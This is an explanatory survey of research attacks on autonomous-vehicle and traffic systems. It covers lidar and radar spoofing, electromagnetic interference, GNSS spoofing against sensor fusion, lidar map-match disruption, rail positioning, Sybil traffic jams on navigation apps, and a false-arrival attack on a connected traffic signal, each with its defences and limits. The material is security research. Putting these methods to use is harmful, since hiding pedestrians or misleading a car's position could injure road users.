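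The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes the result as a false obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead in Baidu's Apollo driving software. Another survey, *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), gives a claimed success rate of 75%. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) then presented an attack that used up to 200 points and did not require knowledge of the network's internals.

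Attacks that hide objects developed more slowly. An early attempt flooded the lidar with a strong continuous laser, but it hid only a metal plate about 40 centimetres across, for less than four seconds. In 2023 Cao and colleagues found a more effective method. Most lidars discard any point closer than a set minimum distance, because measurements at very short range are unreliable. The researchers timed their laser pulses to make an object's points appear closer than that, so the lidar deleted them. They could remove about 4,000 points, enough to hide a pedestrian. Laser Focus World's *LiDAR sensors have fixable security vulnerability* reports that the researchers advised manufacturers to update the sensors or train the software to look for the traces that false reflections leave.

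This attack doesn't require a neural network to make an error, because the pedestrian's points never reach the network. Other hiding attacks depend on machine learning. In one, the attacker adds up to 200 points inside the space a car occupies. Real cars return points mostly from their surfaces, so the extra points can make a detector miss the car. Attackers can also fool a detector without a laser. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* describes a specially shaped object that, when placed on a vehicle's roof, hid the whole vehicle from lidar perception 80% of the time. Later studies found that the position of such an object matters more than its shape, so an ordinary object in the right place can be enough.

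### Randomised timing and pulse fingerprinting

Nearly all the laser results above came from one model, the Velodyne VLP-16, which dates from 2016. Sato and colleagues tested nine lidars, three from that first generation and six newer ones. Many of the newer models randomly vary the interval between pulses, a feature called timing randomisation. At least one used pulse fingerprinting, which probably means it sends pulses in pairs and rejects returns whose spacing doesn't match. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop neighbouring lidars interfering with each other, not to stop attackers.

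On the VLP-16, better optics and electronics let the researchers place more than 6,000 points in a pattern of their choice. Each point was off by about 10 centimetres, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres from one scan to the next. With that many points, an attacker can draw a complete car without having to find a weakness in the neural network.

The VLP-16 was the only one of the nine lidars on which this worked. Another first-generation model, the VLP-32c, fires two lasers at once, so a false pulse always creates two points at the same distance. Randomised timing also ruins the pattern, because if the lidar fires δ seconds earlier or later than the attacker predicted, the false point moves by c × δ / 2. The resulting spread, measured in five newer lidars, ranged from 1.5 to 110 metres, and even the smallest spread would badly blur the outline of a car.

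The 2023 removal attack also needs synchronisation, so it failed on the newer lidars too. The researchers replaced it with high-frequency removal, which doesn't require predicting when the lidar will fire. The attacker fires pulses more often than the lidar does, so that a false pulse arrives during every measurement. If the false pulses are T seconds apart and c is the speed of light, each affected point lands at a random distance between zero and c × T / 2. This makes the object's shape disappear, although the attacker can't choose where the points go.

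| Lidar | Adding a chosen shape | Synchronised removal | High-frequency removal, share of points in the attacked area |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16, neither feature | Works | Works | 78% |
| Three models with randomised timing | Fails | Fails | 25%, 80% and 91% |
| XT32, with pulse fingerprinting | Fails | Fails | 2% |

The 25% figure comes from a lidar with an unusually tall field of view. The attack worked about as well on it as on other models in the central part of its view, where cars and people appear. The table omits a lidar with randomised timing and an unusual wavelength that the attackers' laser could not match. In an outdoor test, high-frequency removal hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than 10 seconds.

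A spoiled pattern can still cause a false detection. The researchers applied the errors they had measured to 15 simulated scenes with a false car. Without randomised timing, five detector designs trained on the same data reported the car in 80% to 100% of cases. Randomised timing lowered the averages to between 16% and 34%. The results also depended heavily on training data. With randomised timing, one detector design reported the car in an average of 10% of cases when trained on Apollo's data, but in 100% when trained on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. The nuScenes version would report a car from as few as 10 points. The researchers counted any detection that overlapped the intended area, however slightly, which favours the attacker.

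Fingerprinting reduced the success of attacks that hide real objects by 63%, but reduced the success of attacks that add false ones by only 3% on average. On the XT32, about 100 false points still got through because they happened to have the right spacing. That is often enough for a detector to report a car, whereas a real car that loses 100 points keeps most of its points.

A high-frequency removal attack is hard to undo. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the attacked point cloud as nearly random noise, with no structure from which to recover the scene. It proposes working from the raw waveform of the returning light instead. False points can also mislead software that works out a vehicle's position from lidar scans, as Nagata, Koide and colleagues showed in *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026).

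### Hitting a lidar at 60 km/h

Until 2025, nobody had demonstrated lidar spoofing on a vehicle moving faster than about 5 km/h, or on one controlled by driving software. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attempted both in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025.

The roadside system first has to find the lidar. It uses an infrared camera to detect the laser light that every lidar has to emit. Indoors, it found three different models at least 90% of the time at distances up to 20 metres. Earlier researchers had trained software to recognise a lidar in ordinary camera images, but in a comparison test this worked at 5 metres and failed completely at 10.

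The system then has to track the lidar between glimpses, because the beam sweeps past the camera only about ten times a second. In a test with a lidar on a cart, following the brightest spot in the image worked only 68% of the time, partly because sunlight reflected off a street light was sometimes brighter than the lidar. A neural network that compared three successive frames raised this to 95%. Adding a Kalman filter, the prediction formula that cars use for localisation, did not improve the result further.

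A motor turns the lasers to follow the car. At 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree misses by about 1.7 metres, so the researchers used a precise motor and widened the beam by placing two lasers side by side. For attacks that depend on the lidar's timing, a curved mirror collects the faint light that reaches the attacker from the distant lidar. The purpose-built parts cost about $2,300, but the team also used more than $11,000 of laboratory equipment and a laptop.

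In the high-speed tests, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a private road, past a pedestrian who stood 2 metres from the lane. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres from the laser system, and the researchers measured results over the last 70 metres before the pedestrian. They made four runs at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h.

Researchers used a high-frequency removal attack on a Livox Horizon, which has randomised timing but no fingerprinting. They designed an adaptive version for the Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting. Faster pulses are more likely to match the required spacing, but they overheat the attacker's laser and weaken it. The adaptive attack therefore fires rapidly only while the lidar scans the person or car being hidden, and the laser cools in between. In stationary tests on two lidars with fingerprinting, it removed at least 96% of the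 points in a window wide enough for a pedestrian. It also hid a car 12 metres away with 98% success over 15 seconds.

The results at 60 km/h need to be read next to how often each detector missed the pedestrian with no attack at all:

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: attack success | Horizon: missed with no attack | AT128: attack success | AT128: missed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
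| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The Horizon results are strong evidence because the attack hid the pedestrian almost continuously until the car was about 20 metres away, roughly the distance it needs to brake to a stop from 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. Higher speed didn't weaken the attack. The AT128 results show a clear effect beyond 40 metres, but at 20 to 30 metres the pedestrian went undetected about half the time with or without the attack. Sato and colleagues attribute the decline at shorter range mainly to their receiver, which sometimes missed the lidar's light, so the attack never fired. Because the detector often missed the pedestrian even without the attack, it is hard to tell how much of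 the remaining success the attack caused.

They also tried an appearing attack at 60 km/h on a VLP-32c, the older model on which false points always appear in pairs. The attack placed about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres from the false wall. The pairs did not get in the way, probably because a flat wall needs little detail.

The final test used a PIXKIT, a small development vehicle with a VLP-32c lidar, controlled by the open-source driving system Autoware.ai. With no attack, it stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under a high-frequency removal attack, travelling at up to 5 km/h, it drove into the inflatable car. In a separate run at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued. The detection software grouped nearby points by distance and used no machine learning, so retraining a neural network would not have helped.

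Sato and colleagues used a human driver in the high-speed tests and ran the driving software only at low speed. They say their facilities did not allow them to combine the two. Their system aims only from side to side, so it assumes a flat, straight road and a lidar at a known height. It can follow only one lidar at a time. They note that commercial robotaxis may have their own protections, and they informed companies with Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles before publication. The team's later journal article, *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), also covers detecting the attacks.

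### PhantomLiDAR: interference instead of laser light

A lidar's wires and circuits can pick up radio waves, much as an antenna does. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used this to attack five lidars with electromagnetic interference, producing four effects. Manufacturers test lidars for resistance to ordinary interference, but the tests did not prevent the attack.

The mildest effect of the interference was an error of about 10 centimetres in measured distance, which occurred in four of the five lidars. Interference distorts the electrical pulse that the returning light produces, so the lidar mistimes the pulse's peak. The error would do little harm by itself. When the researchers added errors of that size to recorded street scenes, five detectors kept at least 92% of their normal precision.

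Interference could also remove points, and the researchers identified two causes by slowly turning down the power. In some cases the missing points returned gradually, which suggests that the interference had been drowning out the real pulses. In others they all returned at once, because the lidar had been discarding good measurements after wrongly detecting a fault. A lidar monitors its own temperature and voltage, and it can discard points when it detects a fault. During the attack, a temperature reading that should have stayed near 40 °C swung between −200 and 150 °C. Removal worked on all five models, but it erased the entire point cloud on only two.

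The third effect was a shutdown. On the VLP-16, the recorded rotation speed dropped from 600 to 19 turns per minute before the lidar switched itself off. Jin and colleagues think the interference corrupted the sensor that monitors the motor. The lidar stayed off after the attack until someone restarted it. The attack shut down two of the five lidars, both older designs, and only from 30 to 50 centimetres away. An attacker could get that close to a car at a red light. Shutting down is sensible when the motor really fails, partly because a stationary laser can injure people's eyes, so the attack exploits a safety feature.

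The fourth effect was adding false points, including a pattern shaped like a pedestrian. The team added more than 16,000 points on the VLP-16, compared with the 3,000 they cite for earlier laser attacks at the same rotation speed. Interference affects almost all of the lidar's view, whereas a laser reaches only the part that faces it.

The main limitation is distance, since removal worked from at most 5.5 metres away, compared with more than 30 metres for laser attacks. But the attack needs little aiming. At 1 metre, the antenna could point up to 35 degrees to one side and still hide a car. The researchers also tested the attack on a vehicle moving at less than 10 km/h. When they attacked from a car driving close by, they hid that car in 87.2% of 500 lidar frames. When they attacked from the roadside as the vehicle turned, they succeeded in 83.5% of 200 frames. They did not test a commercial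 automated vehicle, whose other sensors and safety checks might change the outcome.

### Distance and speed from a radar sweep

Most car radars don't time a single pulse. They transmit a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily, called a chirp, and compare the returning echo with the wave they are sending at that moment. The echo left earlier, so its frequency is lower. The difference is the beat frequency:

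f = 2 × R × S / c,

where R is the distance and S is the rate at which the frequency rises, in hertz per second. Suppose an object is 50 metres away and the frequency rises by 30 megahertz every microsecond. The echo takes a third of a microsecond to return, and in that time the outgoing wave has risen by 10 megahertz. A beat frequency of 10 megahertz therefore means 50 metres.

To measure speed, the radar sends a rapid series of chirps and compares the phase of their echoes, meaning where each wave is in its cycle. If the chirps are 50 microseconds apart, a car approaching at 10 metres per second moves half a millimetre between them, which shortens the round trip by a millimetre. With a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, this shifts the phase by about a quarter of a cycle, and the radar converts that shift into speed.

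An attacker can falsify both distance and speed. A copy of the chirp that arrives 20 nanoseconds late looks like an object 3 metres further away. Raising the beat frequency by 1 megahertz adds 5 metres in the example above. To fake a speed, the attacker shifts the phase by a fixed amount with every chirp. The false distance must then change at a matching rate, or the object's apparent speed will not fit its change in position. In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, Komissarov and Wool (2021) built a device that falsified the two together, so that the false object moved as a real vehicle could.

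Most early attacks relied on the attacker already knowing the radar's settings. *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that doesn't need this knowledge. It picks up six of the radar's frames, each a series of chirps, and works out the chirps' timing and slope. In 90% of attempts, the false object it created appeared within 1.09 metres of the intended distance and within 0.12 metres per second of the intended speed.

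MadRadar can also hide real objects. A radar compares the signal at each combination of distance and speed with the signal around it, and reports an object only if that spot clearly stands out. The attacker sends chirps with almost the same slope as the radar's own. The slight difference makes the beat frequency drift during each chirp, which smears the false signal across the area around the real object. This raises the background, so the real echo no longer stands out. If the attacker hides a car this way and adds a false one nearby, the car appears to the radar to have moved.

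Hunt and colleagues describe this as the first hiding attack on such a radar. But *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) had already reported using noise to hide physical objects, so MadRadar's clearer advance is that it needs no prior knowledge of the radar's settings. Hunt and colleagues say that existing methods of suppressing interference, which cut out brief disturbances in the received signal, don't detect their hiding signal. They also report success against radars that vary their settings at random, a defence that works better for lidar.

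Much of the detailed evaluation was done in simulation because the prototype was expensive and limited, but the team also ran the attacks with real hardware. The study covers an object's distance and speed but not its direction, and it tests attacks on radar alone, without the cameras that most cars also have.

An attacker can also avoid having to learn the radar's settings by altering the radar's own signal and sending it back, since that signal already has the right slope. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey of attacks on radio sensing, describes mmSpoof, which does this with an electronic reflector. Its developers tested it on commercial car radars in moving traffic and achieved a range of more than 100 metres.

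## How can a vehicle be misled about where it is?

An automated car can detect every obstacle correctly and still leave the road if it is wrong about its own position. Shen, Won and colleagues explain in *Drift with Devil* (2020) that in Baidu's Apollo and similar systems, perception only reports obstacles, and localisation alone determines whether the car is in its lane. They calculate that a sideways error of 0.9 metres takes a car off a local road, and 2.4 metres puts it in the oncoming lane. Researchers have produced errors of that size by falsifying satellite signals and by attacking the lidar.

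### Position from the timing of satellite signals

A satellite receiver finds its position by timing radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts where it is and when it sent the signal. The receiver compares the sending time with its own clock and multiplies the difference by the speed of light, c. Its clock is never exact, so the range it measures to satellite i is

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c × b,

where sᵢ is the satellite's position, x is the receiver's position and b is the clock's error. The position has three coordinates, which makes four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds in one signal changes that range by 3 metres.

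Satellite navigation signals are very faint when they reach a vehicle. The civil signals have a public format, and most carry nothing that proves who sent them. If an attacker broadcasts a stronger imitation, the receiver can lock on to it instead.

Jamming drowns out satellite signals with noise, so the receiver can't calculate its position. Spoofing makes it calculate a wrong one. The attacker can forge new signals whose timing fits a chosen position, or record genuine signals and rebroadcast them, which is called a replay attack. If the attacker delays all the replayed signals equally, the delay changes only the receiver's clock offset, b, and the receiver calculates the position of the antenna that recorded them. Delaying some satellites' signals more than others moves the calculated position elsewhere.

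Spoofing also happens outside laboratories. Shen and colleagues cite an investigation that counted 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian ship systems in Russia since 2016, and other researchers have spoofed Tesla cars. False positions can lead a car gradually off its route, or make a parked car appear to move or a moving car appear to stand still. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) notes that many small steps in the same direction are much harder to detect than one large jump.

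### How a filter weighs a false position

Automated cars rarely rely on satellites alone. The Kalman filter described earlier corrects its predicted position with both lidar map matches and satellite fixes. According to Zhang and colleagues, this makes an attack harder, because a false input matters only if it dominates the combined estimate.

The size of the correction depends on two variances, which are expected squared errors. P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the new measurement. For a position along one line, the gain K and the new estimate are

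K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction).

Suppose P is 0.04 m² (a typical error of 20 centimetres) and R is 0.01 m² (10 centimetres). The gain is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8. If the prediction is correct and a false satellite fix is off by 0.5 metres, the estimate moves by 0.4 metres.

Many filters first check whether the measurement is plausible. They square the difference between measurement and prediction, divide by P + R, and treat the measurement as an outlier if the result exceeds a threshold, usually 3.841. The false fix above scores 0.25 / 0.05, or 5, so this test would catch it. But an offset of up to about 0.44 metres would pass and could move the estimate by up to about 0.35 metres.

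A more confident filter is much harder to mislead. If P is only 0.0025 m², the gain falls to 0.2 and the largest offset that passes is 22 centimetres, which moves the estimate by about 4 centimetres. Uncertainty helps the attacker because the filter then accepts larger errors and also gives them more weight.

A correct lidar reading should then pull the estimate back, but the correction is small if the lidar matches the map poorly. In the first example, the false fix reduces P to 0.008 m². If the lidar's own variance is 0.04 m², its gain is only 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.04), or one sixth, so a correct reading removes about 6 of the 35 centimetres. If later false fixes push the estimate far enough from the true position, the outlier test starts to reject the correct lidar readings.

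### Waiting until the filter is unsure

Shen and colleagues found this happening in Apollo's localisation software, which combines satellite, lidar and inertial data, and called it the take-over effect. At every point in a four-minute recording of a real drive, they searched for the most damaging series of ten false fixes, sent one per second. In 76% of cases, the worst series shifted the position by less than the 0.9 metres needed to leave a local road. But in 14%, the error grew exponentially and exceeded 2 metres. In a simulated drive without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 8 centimetres.

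Fusion therefore protects the vehicle most of the time, but ordinary noise creates exceptions. The take-over effect was most strongly associated with high uncertainty in the filter and in the lidar match.

An attacker cannot see these uncertainties, so the FusionRipper attack relies on their visible effect. The attacker follows the target in another vehicle and applies a small, constant false offset, which has little effect when the filter's uncertainty is low. If the target drifts as far as a lane line, the uncertainty is probably high, and the attacker starts increasing the offset exponentially. The car moves in the opposite direction to the false offset because it steers to correct an error that exists only in its position estimate.

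They tested the attack on six recordings, one from Apollo and five from a public South Korean dataset, and let each attack last up to two minutes:

| Attack | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Best settings for each recording, lowest result | 97% | 91.3% |
| Settings chosen from other recordings, average | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Random offsets, Apollo recording | 3.7% | 0.2% |

Each percentage is the share of starting points from which the attack succeeded. The first row is an upper limit, since a real attacker would not know the best settings for a particular drive. The second row is more realistic, although the attacker would first have to spend up to half a day trying the attack on other vehicles of the same model.

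Two of the Korean recordings came from highways, where the car has to drift further to leave the road. For all five recordings, the researchers had to assume that the lidar match was always correct, which should have made the attack harder. They also ran the complete Apollo system in two simulated scenarios, and the car hit a road barrier in one and a stop sign in the other.

The team never attacked a real automated car, because of the cost and the legal restrictions on satellite spoofing. Their results also assume that the attacker can track the target to within centimetres. Tripling the expected errors in the false fixes lowered the success rates in the Apollo recording to 84.3% and 74.2%. The team had access to no production-grade software other than Apollo's, so they could not say whether companies such as Waymo had the same weakness. According to Shen (2021), they warned 29 companies,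 of which 17 began investigating and one had started work on a fix.

Better sensors would shorten the uncertain periods, but Shen and colleagues doubted that sensors would improve enough soon. In the short term, they favoured checking the estimated position against a camera that detects lane lines. This is promising because the attack has to push the car out of its lane. But worn markings and intended lane changes could cause false alarms, and an attacker could mislead the camera too, for example with the road patches described earlier. Even if the check detects an attack, the car still lacks a trustworthy position, and it may have to stop in a highway lane because it can't safely locate the shoulder.

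*The Ghost Navigator* (2025) examines how a car's motion, such as accelerating from a standstill or through a turn, affects spoofing of position estimates that combine several sensors. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) presents a detection method that compares the distance implied by successive satellite fixes with the distance implied by onboard motion sensors, and tracks how the gap changes over time. On one dataset, the method detected both attacks within four measurements of the start, though two attacks are very few to judge it by.

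Such checks assume that the attacker can't match the car's motion. In *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor*, Jung and Yoon (2025) used a separate motion sensor to estimate the target's movements and adjusted the false positions to match them. In their experiments, they injected false values without triggering detection. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) argues more generally that a false route can agree with both the car's motion and the road network, so numerical consistency may not be enough.

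### Disturbing a lidar map match

Lidar gives a car another way to find its position. The software lays the latest scan over a stored map or over earlier scans, then shifts and turns it until the points fit. In mathematical terms, it looks for the shift and turn T that minimises

Σ e(T·pᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is a point in the scan and e is its distance from the matching part of the map.

Some objects matter far more to this match than others. Between two long, smooth walls, the walls fix the car's sideways position, but the scan fits almost as well a few metres further along. A single signpost may be all that fixes the car's position along the walls. If an attacker hides the post from the lidar, the match can shift forwards or backwards, giving the car the wrong position.

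Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, worked out how to find such weak spots. For each scan, they calculate

H = Σ JᵢᵀJᵢ,

where Jᵢ describes how point i's distance from the map changes as the software adjusts the position. The eigenvector of H with the smallest eigenvalue, u, is the direction in which the scan constrains the position least. The same calculation for a single point gives vᵢ, the direction that the point constrains most. The point's score is |u · vᵢ|. It is close to 1 for the signpost, which constrains the weak direction, and close to 0 for the walls.

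A laser attack covers only part of the lidar's view, about 80 degrees, so the important points also have to lie close together. The researchers divide the view into 5-degree sectors and score the whole scan as

V = Σ sₖ × (8 − dₖ),

where sₖ is the total of the point scores in sector k and dₖ is the number of sectors between it and the highest-scoring one. Important points within 40 degrees of that sector raise V, and those further away lower it. Open ground with one cluster of objects scores high. A street enclosed by buildings scores low, because the attack leaves plenty of useful points intact.

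In simulation, the score V was informative but not reliable enough to certify a place as safe. With the localisation program KISS-ICP, attacks that replaced real points with noise caused average errors of at most 0.3 metres where V was below −1,000, and 8.8 metres where it was higher. But false walls caused average errors of 7.7 metres in the same program when V was between −3,000 and −1,000.

Lasers at the ten highest-scoring spots did worse than lasers placed at random. In attacks that remove points, the average error was 0.4 metres for the high-scoring spots and 1.1 metres for the random ones. It rose to 14.1 metres when the program also worked out where the lines of sight to the important objects crossed.

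The team then attacked a moving ground robot outdoors from up to 50 metres away. The table gives the error in its estimated position for three localisation programs:

| Program | Removing real points | Adding a false wall |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

False walls had generally worked better in simulation, but outdoors the attackers could falsify only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers.

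These errors are larger than the width of many lanes, but the robot was an easier target than a robotaxi. The researchers assumed that it relied on lidar alone and followed a fixed route known to the attacker, as a shuttle bus might. They also limited the lidar's range to 50 metres, which probably left fewer distant objects to stabilise the match. They suggest pulse fingerprinting and adding inertial sensors as defences, but did not test either against this attack. An operator could use the same score to decide where a robot needs other sensors besides lidar.

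### Satellite positioning on railways

A train's track limits where it can be, so the main danger is an error in its estimated position along the line, which changes where the onboard computer starts to brake. A sideways error could still make the train appear to be on a parallel track, often only about 4 metres away.

ETCS largely avoids the problem because it uses satellites only as a clock. Darowski and colleagues still consider the clock a risk. They place satellite jamming in the lowest of five classes of attacker effort, and spoofing no higher than the second lowest. In their worst case, false satellite time makes the onboard clock drift so far that a train significantly overruns its movement authority. They judged this using a risk model, not a test on a train. They suggest keeping accurate time on board without satellites, which in their model fully deals with this threat.

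US railroads rely more on satellite positioning. In the version of Positive Train Control that the large freight railroads use, the locomotive combines GPS with wheel measurements and a stored track map. A false satellite position can therefore reach the system that enforces braking, though the other two sources provide some check. Amtrak's system on the Northeast Corridor uses transponders in the track instead. European developers are working on "virtual balises", points on a digital map that the train would detect by satellite positioning. These would reduce the need for trackside equipment but expose ETCS to satellite errors that don't affect it today.

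Chinese engineers have proposed a high-speed rail control system that would rely more on low-orbit satellites and less on trackside equipment. Chen (2026), in *China mulls space-based control system for high-speed rail. Can it be hacked?*, traces the idea to the Wenzhou collision of 2011, which killed 40 people. Lightning had damaged a trackside circuit, so the control centre could no longer detect one train and cleared the line for the train behind it.

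The proposal would also send movement authorities, which give trains permission to move, through the satellites, according to The Star's version of the article. An attack on the link could therefore affect both that permission and a train's estimate of its position. The engineers, led by Shen Xiangyu at an institute of the state-owned signalling company CRSC, published an analysis of the threats in May 2026, including an attacker imitating the satellite network's signals. Because the study assesses a proposed system, it can identify routes of attack but provides little evidence of how often they would succeed.

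### Signed satellite signals

Europe's Galileo satellites broadcast a digital signature that receivers can check. The service, OSNMA, became operational on 24 July 2025. EUSPA's *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* explains that a receiver needs only public keys and suitable software, so it has no secret key to protect. If a forger changes the navigation data, the signature no longer matches.

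Road transport has begun to use OSNMA, but not to steer vehicles. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have had to carry a smart tachograph (the device that records driving times) with OSNMA. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) also lists timing receivers and Romanian patrol vessels among the early users, and names autonomous driving as an emerging possibility.

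OSNMA does not stop jamming. It protects the message's content but not its time of arrival, and a receiver needs both to calculate its position. An attacker can therefore replay a genuine signal late, which changes the measured range but leaves the signature intact. Receivers catch long delays by comparing the message's time with their own clocks. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) describes an earlier attack by Wang and colleagues that worked against a receiver with OSNMA by keeping the delay short enough to pass this check.

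A second Galileo service is meant to authenticate the ranging signal itself by encrypting the code that receivers use to measure distance. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* says testing began on some satellites in December 2025, with encryption on all but three satellites planned within 2026. An attacker who can't predict the code should find it much harder to forge a signal or send one early. The attacker could still rebroadcast the encrypted signal late, so a car would also need to check its satellite position and clock against its other sensors.

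## How can false traffic data mislead routing, signals and connected cars?

Navigation apps, some traffic signals and connected cars act on reports from phones and vehicles. An attacker who owns one of these devices can make it report a false position or speed, which is a form of false data injection. This is far easier than overpowering a satellite signal or keeping a laser on a moving car.

### Traffic jams made of phones

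A navigation service estimates traffic from its users' phones, which regularly send it their positions. It uses these to calculate how fast the phones are moving along each stretch of road. Where they move slowly, the map shows the road in red and the route planner allows more time for it, so the planner may send drivers another way.

In early 2020 the German artist Simon Weckert released a video of a handcart carrying 99 phones, all using Google Maps for navigation, through Berlin. Empty streets turned red on the map as the cart passed. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) reports that, according to Weckert, the cart had to keep moving, and Maps showed normal traffic again if a single vehicle drove past at normal speed.

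The evidence is mainly Weckert's own account, which he confirmed in an interview for Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020). A Google Maps engineer also said publicly that he believed it was possible. *Google Maps Hacks*, the Japan Media Arts Festival's page about the award the work later won, presents diverting real cars as part of the performance, but a red line on a map does not show that any driver changed route.

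For *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) wrote software that posed as phones and sent invented journeys to the live service of Waze, a navigation app owned by Google. Security researchers call such false identities Sybils when one attacker controls many of them.

By mixing slow and fast simulated cars, the team worked out how Waze combined conflicting reports. It gave extra weight to the majority:

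S = (N₁ × S₁ + N₂ × A) / (N₁ + N₂),

where N₁ and S₁ are the number and speed of the cars in the larger group, N₂ is the number in the smaller group and A is the average speed of all the cars. Suppose four real cars pass at 60 mph. If three false cars report 10 mph, the formula gives 51 mph. If five do, it gives 20 mph. An attacker therefore needs only slightly more false cars than there are real ones.

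By this formula, one passing car could not have outweighed Weckert's 99 phones. Google Maps must have handled the reports differently, perhaps by treating phones that travel together as one vehicle. Wang and colleagues also found that their false accidents and roadworks on Waze appeared on Google Maps without verification, although their false jams did not.

On empty roads, one slow simulated car could create a jam. In the largest test, 1,000 simulated cars ran on a single server, and the jam they created on a Texas highway stayed on the map until the hour-long test ended. The researchers worked at night on remote roads and stopped if a real Waze user came near, so the "real" drivers whose data they overrode were also simulated. Their tests and Weckert's were non-malicious demonstrations on live services. The direct effect of a false jam is a slower route, but Android Authority points out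 that the diverted vehicle could be an ambulance.

In April 2016 Waze changed its app to send a user's position only while the user was driving, and to hide where trips began and ended. This mainly addressed a different problem the researchers had reported, that simulated phones could be used to follow individual users. Waze had also begun to require a text-message check for new accounts, but the researchers could get around it. Neither change verified a phone's reported location. Google's 2020 reply to Weckert welcomed "creative uses" of Maps and said the service could tell cars from motorcycles in some regions, but it did not name a countermeasure.

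Wang and colleagues proposed having phones occasionally prove that they are near each other. One phone broadcasts a random code over Wi-Fi, and a phone in a nearby car reports the code back to Waze. In highway tests at about 65 mph, this worked 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart. Over time, these reports link real phones into a network. Simulated phones can link only to each other and to the attacker's own real phones, so they stand out as a separate cluster. In simulation, an attacker needed at least 500 real phones on the road to keep 1,000 false cars hidden. The method makes traffic harder to simulate, but it would not have caught the phones in Weckert's handcart, because they were physically on the road.

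### One false arrival at a traffic light

I-SIG, a traffic-signal system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, uses the position and speed that connected cars broadcast by radio. It reduced total delay by 26.6% in tests at real junctions in Arizona and California. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) investigates whether one car could undo this benefit by broadcasting false data, perhaps while parked at a nearby petrol station.

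I-SIG predicts when each car will reach the stop line. It then looks for the order and length of green lights that minimises

total delay = Σ (rᵢ − aᵢ),

where aᵢ is the predicted arrival time of car i and rᵢ is the time when the queue ahead has cleared and the car can go. With more than 100 cars in the sum, one extra car should hardly matter.

The roadside computer has only a few seconds to plan the signals, so the developers limited each plan to two stages, which together give each stream of traffic one green light. The program first looks for the plans that get the most cars through, and only then compares their delays. If one car is due long after all the others, the plan has to get it through on that single green light while everyone else waits.

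Suppose the last real car in a lane will arrive in 15 seconds, and a false report adds one that will arrive in 40. If the maximum green time allows it, the light stays green for an extra 25 seconds, and 20 cars on the side street wait a combined 500 seconds longer. Making the late car wait for the lane's next green would cause far less delay, but the signal plan doesn't include that next green.

Chen and colleagues tried every possible false arrival on 873 snapshots of simulated traffic. The most damaging one increased total delay in 99.9% of the snapshots, by an average of 68.1%. Since I-SIG normally reduces delay to 73.4% of its former level, drivers would be delayed about 23% more than without it (0.734 × 1.681 ≈ 1.234). When the researchers allowed five-stage plans, the average increase fell to 11.5%.

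Faster roadside computers would solve the problem only once nearly every car has a radio. Until then, I-SIG also has to estimate where the cars without one are. In each lane, it finds the farthest stopped connected car and treats the lane as full of queued cars from there to the stop line. A false report of one car stopped 200 metres back can therefore add about 30 imaginary cars to an empty lane.

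The team then simulated a real junction, using its layout and traffic counts from an hour of their own video. This time the attack continued for the whole hour. The table shows the average increase in total delay:

| Share of cars with radios | Two-stage plans | Five-stage plans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

Five-stage plans did so badly in mixed traffic because they can repeatedly delay the same real cars to serve queues that don't exist. Left-turning cars eventually overflowed their lane and blocked traffic going straight. In one run, about 22% of the cars that arrived during the jam took over seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

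I-SIG's planning algorithm uses no machine learning, and it worked as designed on input that contained one false number. All the attacks took place in simulation. They caused congestion, not conflicting green lights, and the signal hardware still enforced minimum and maximum green times.

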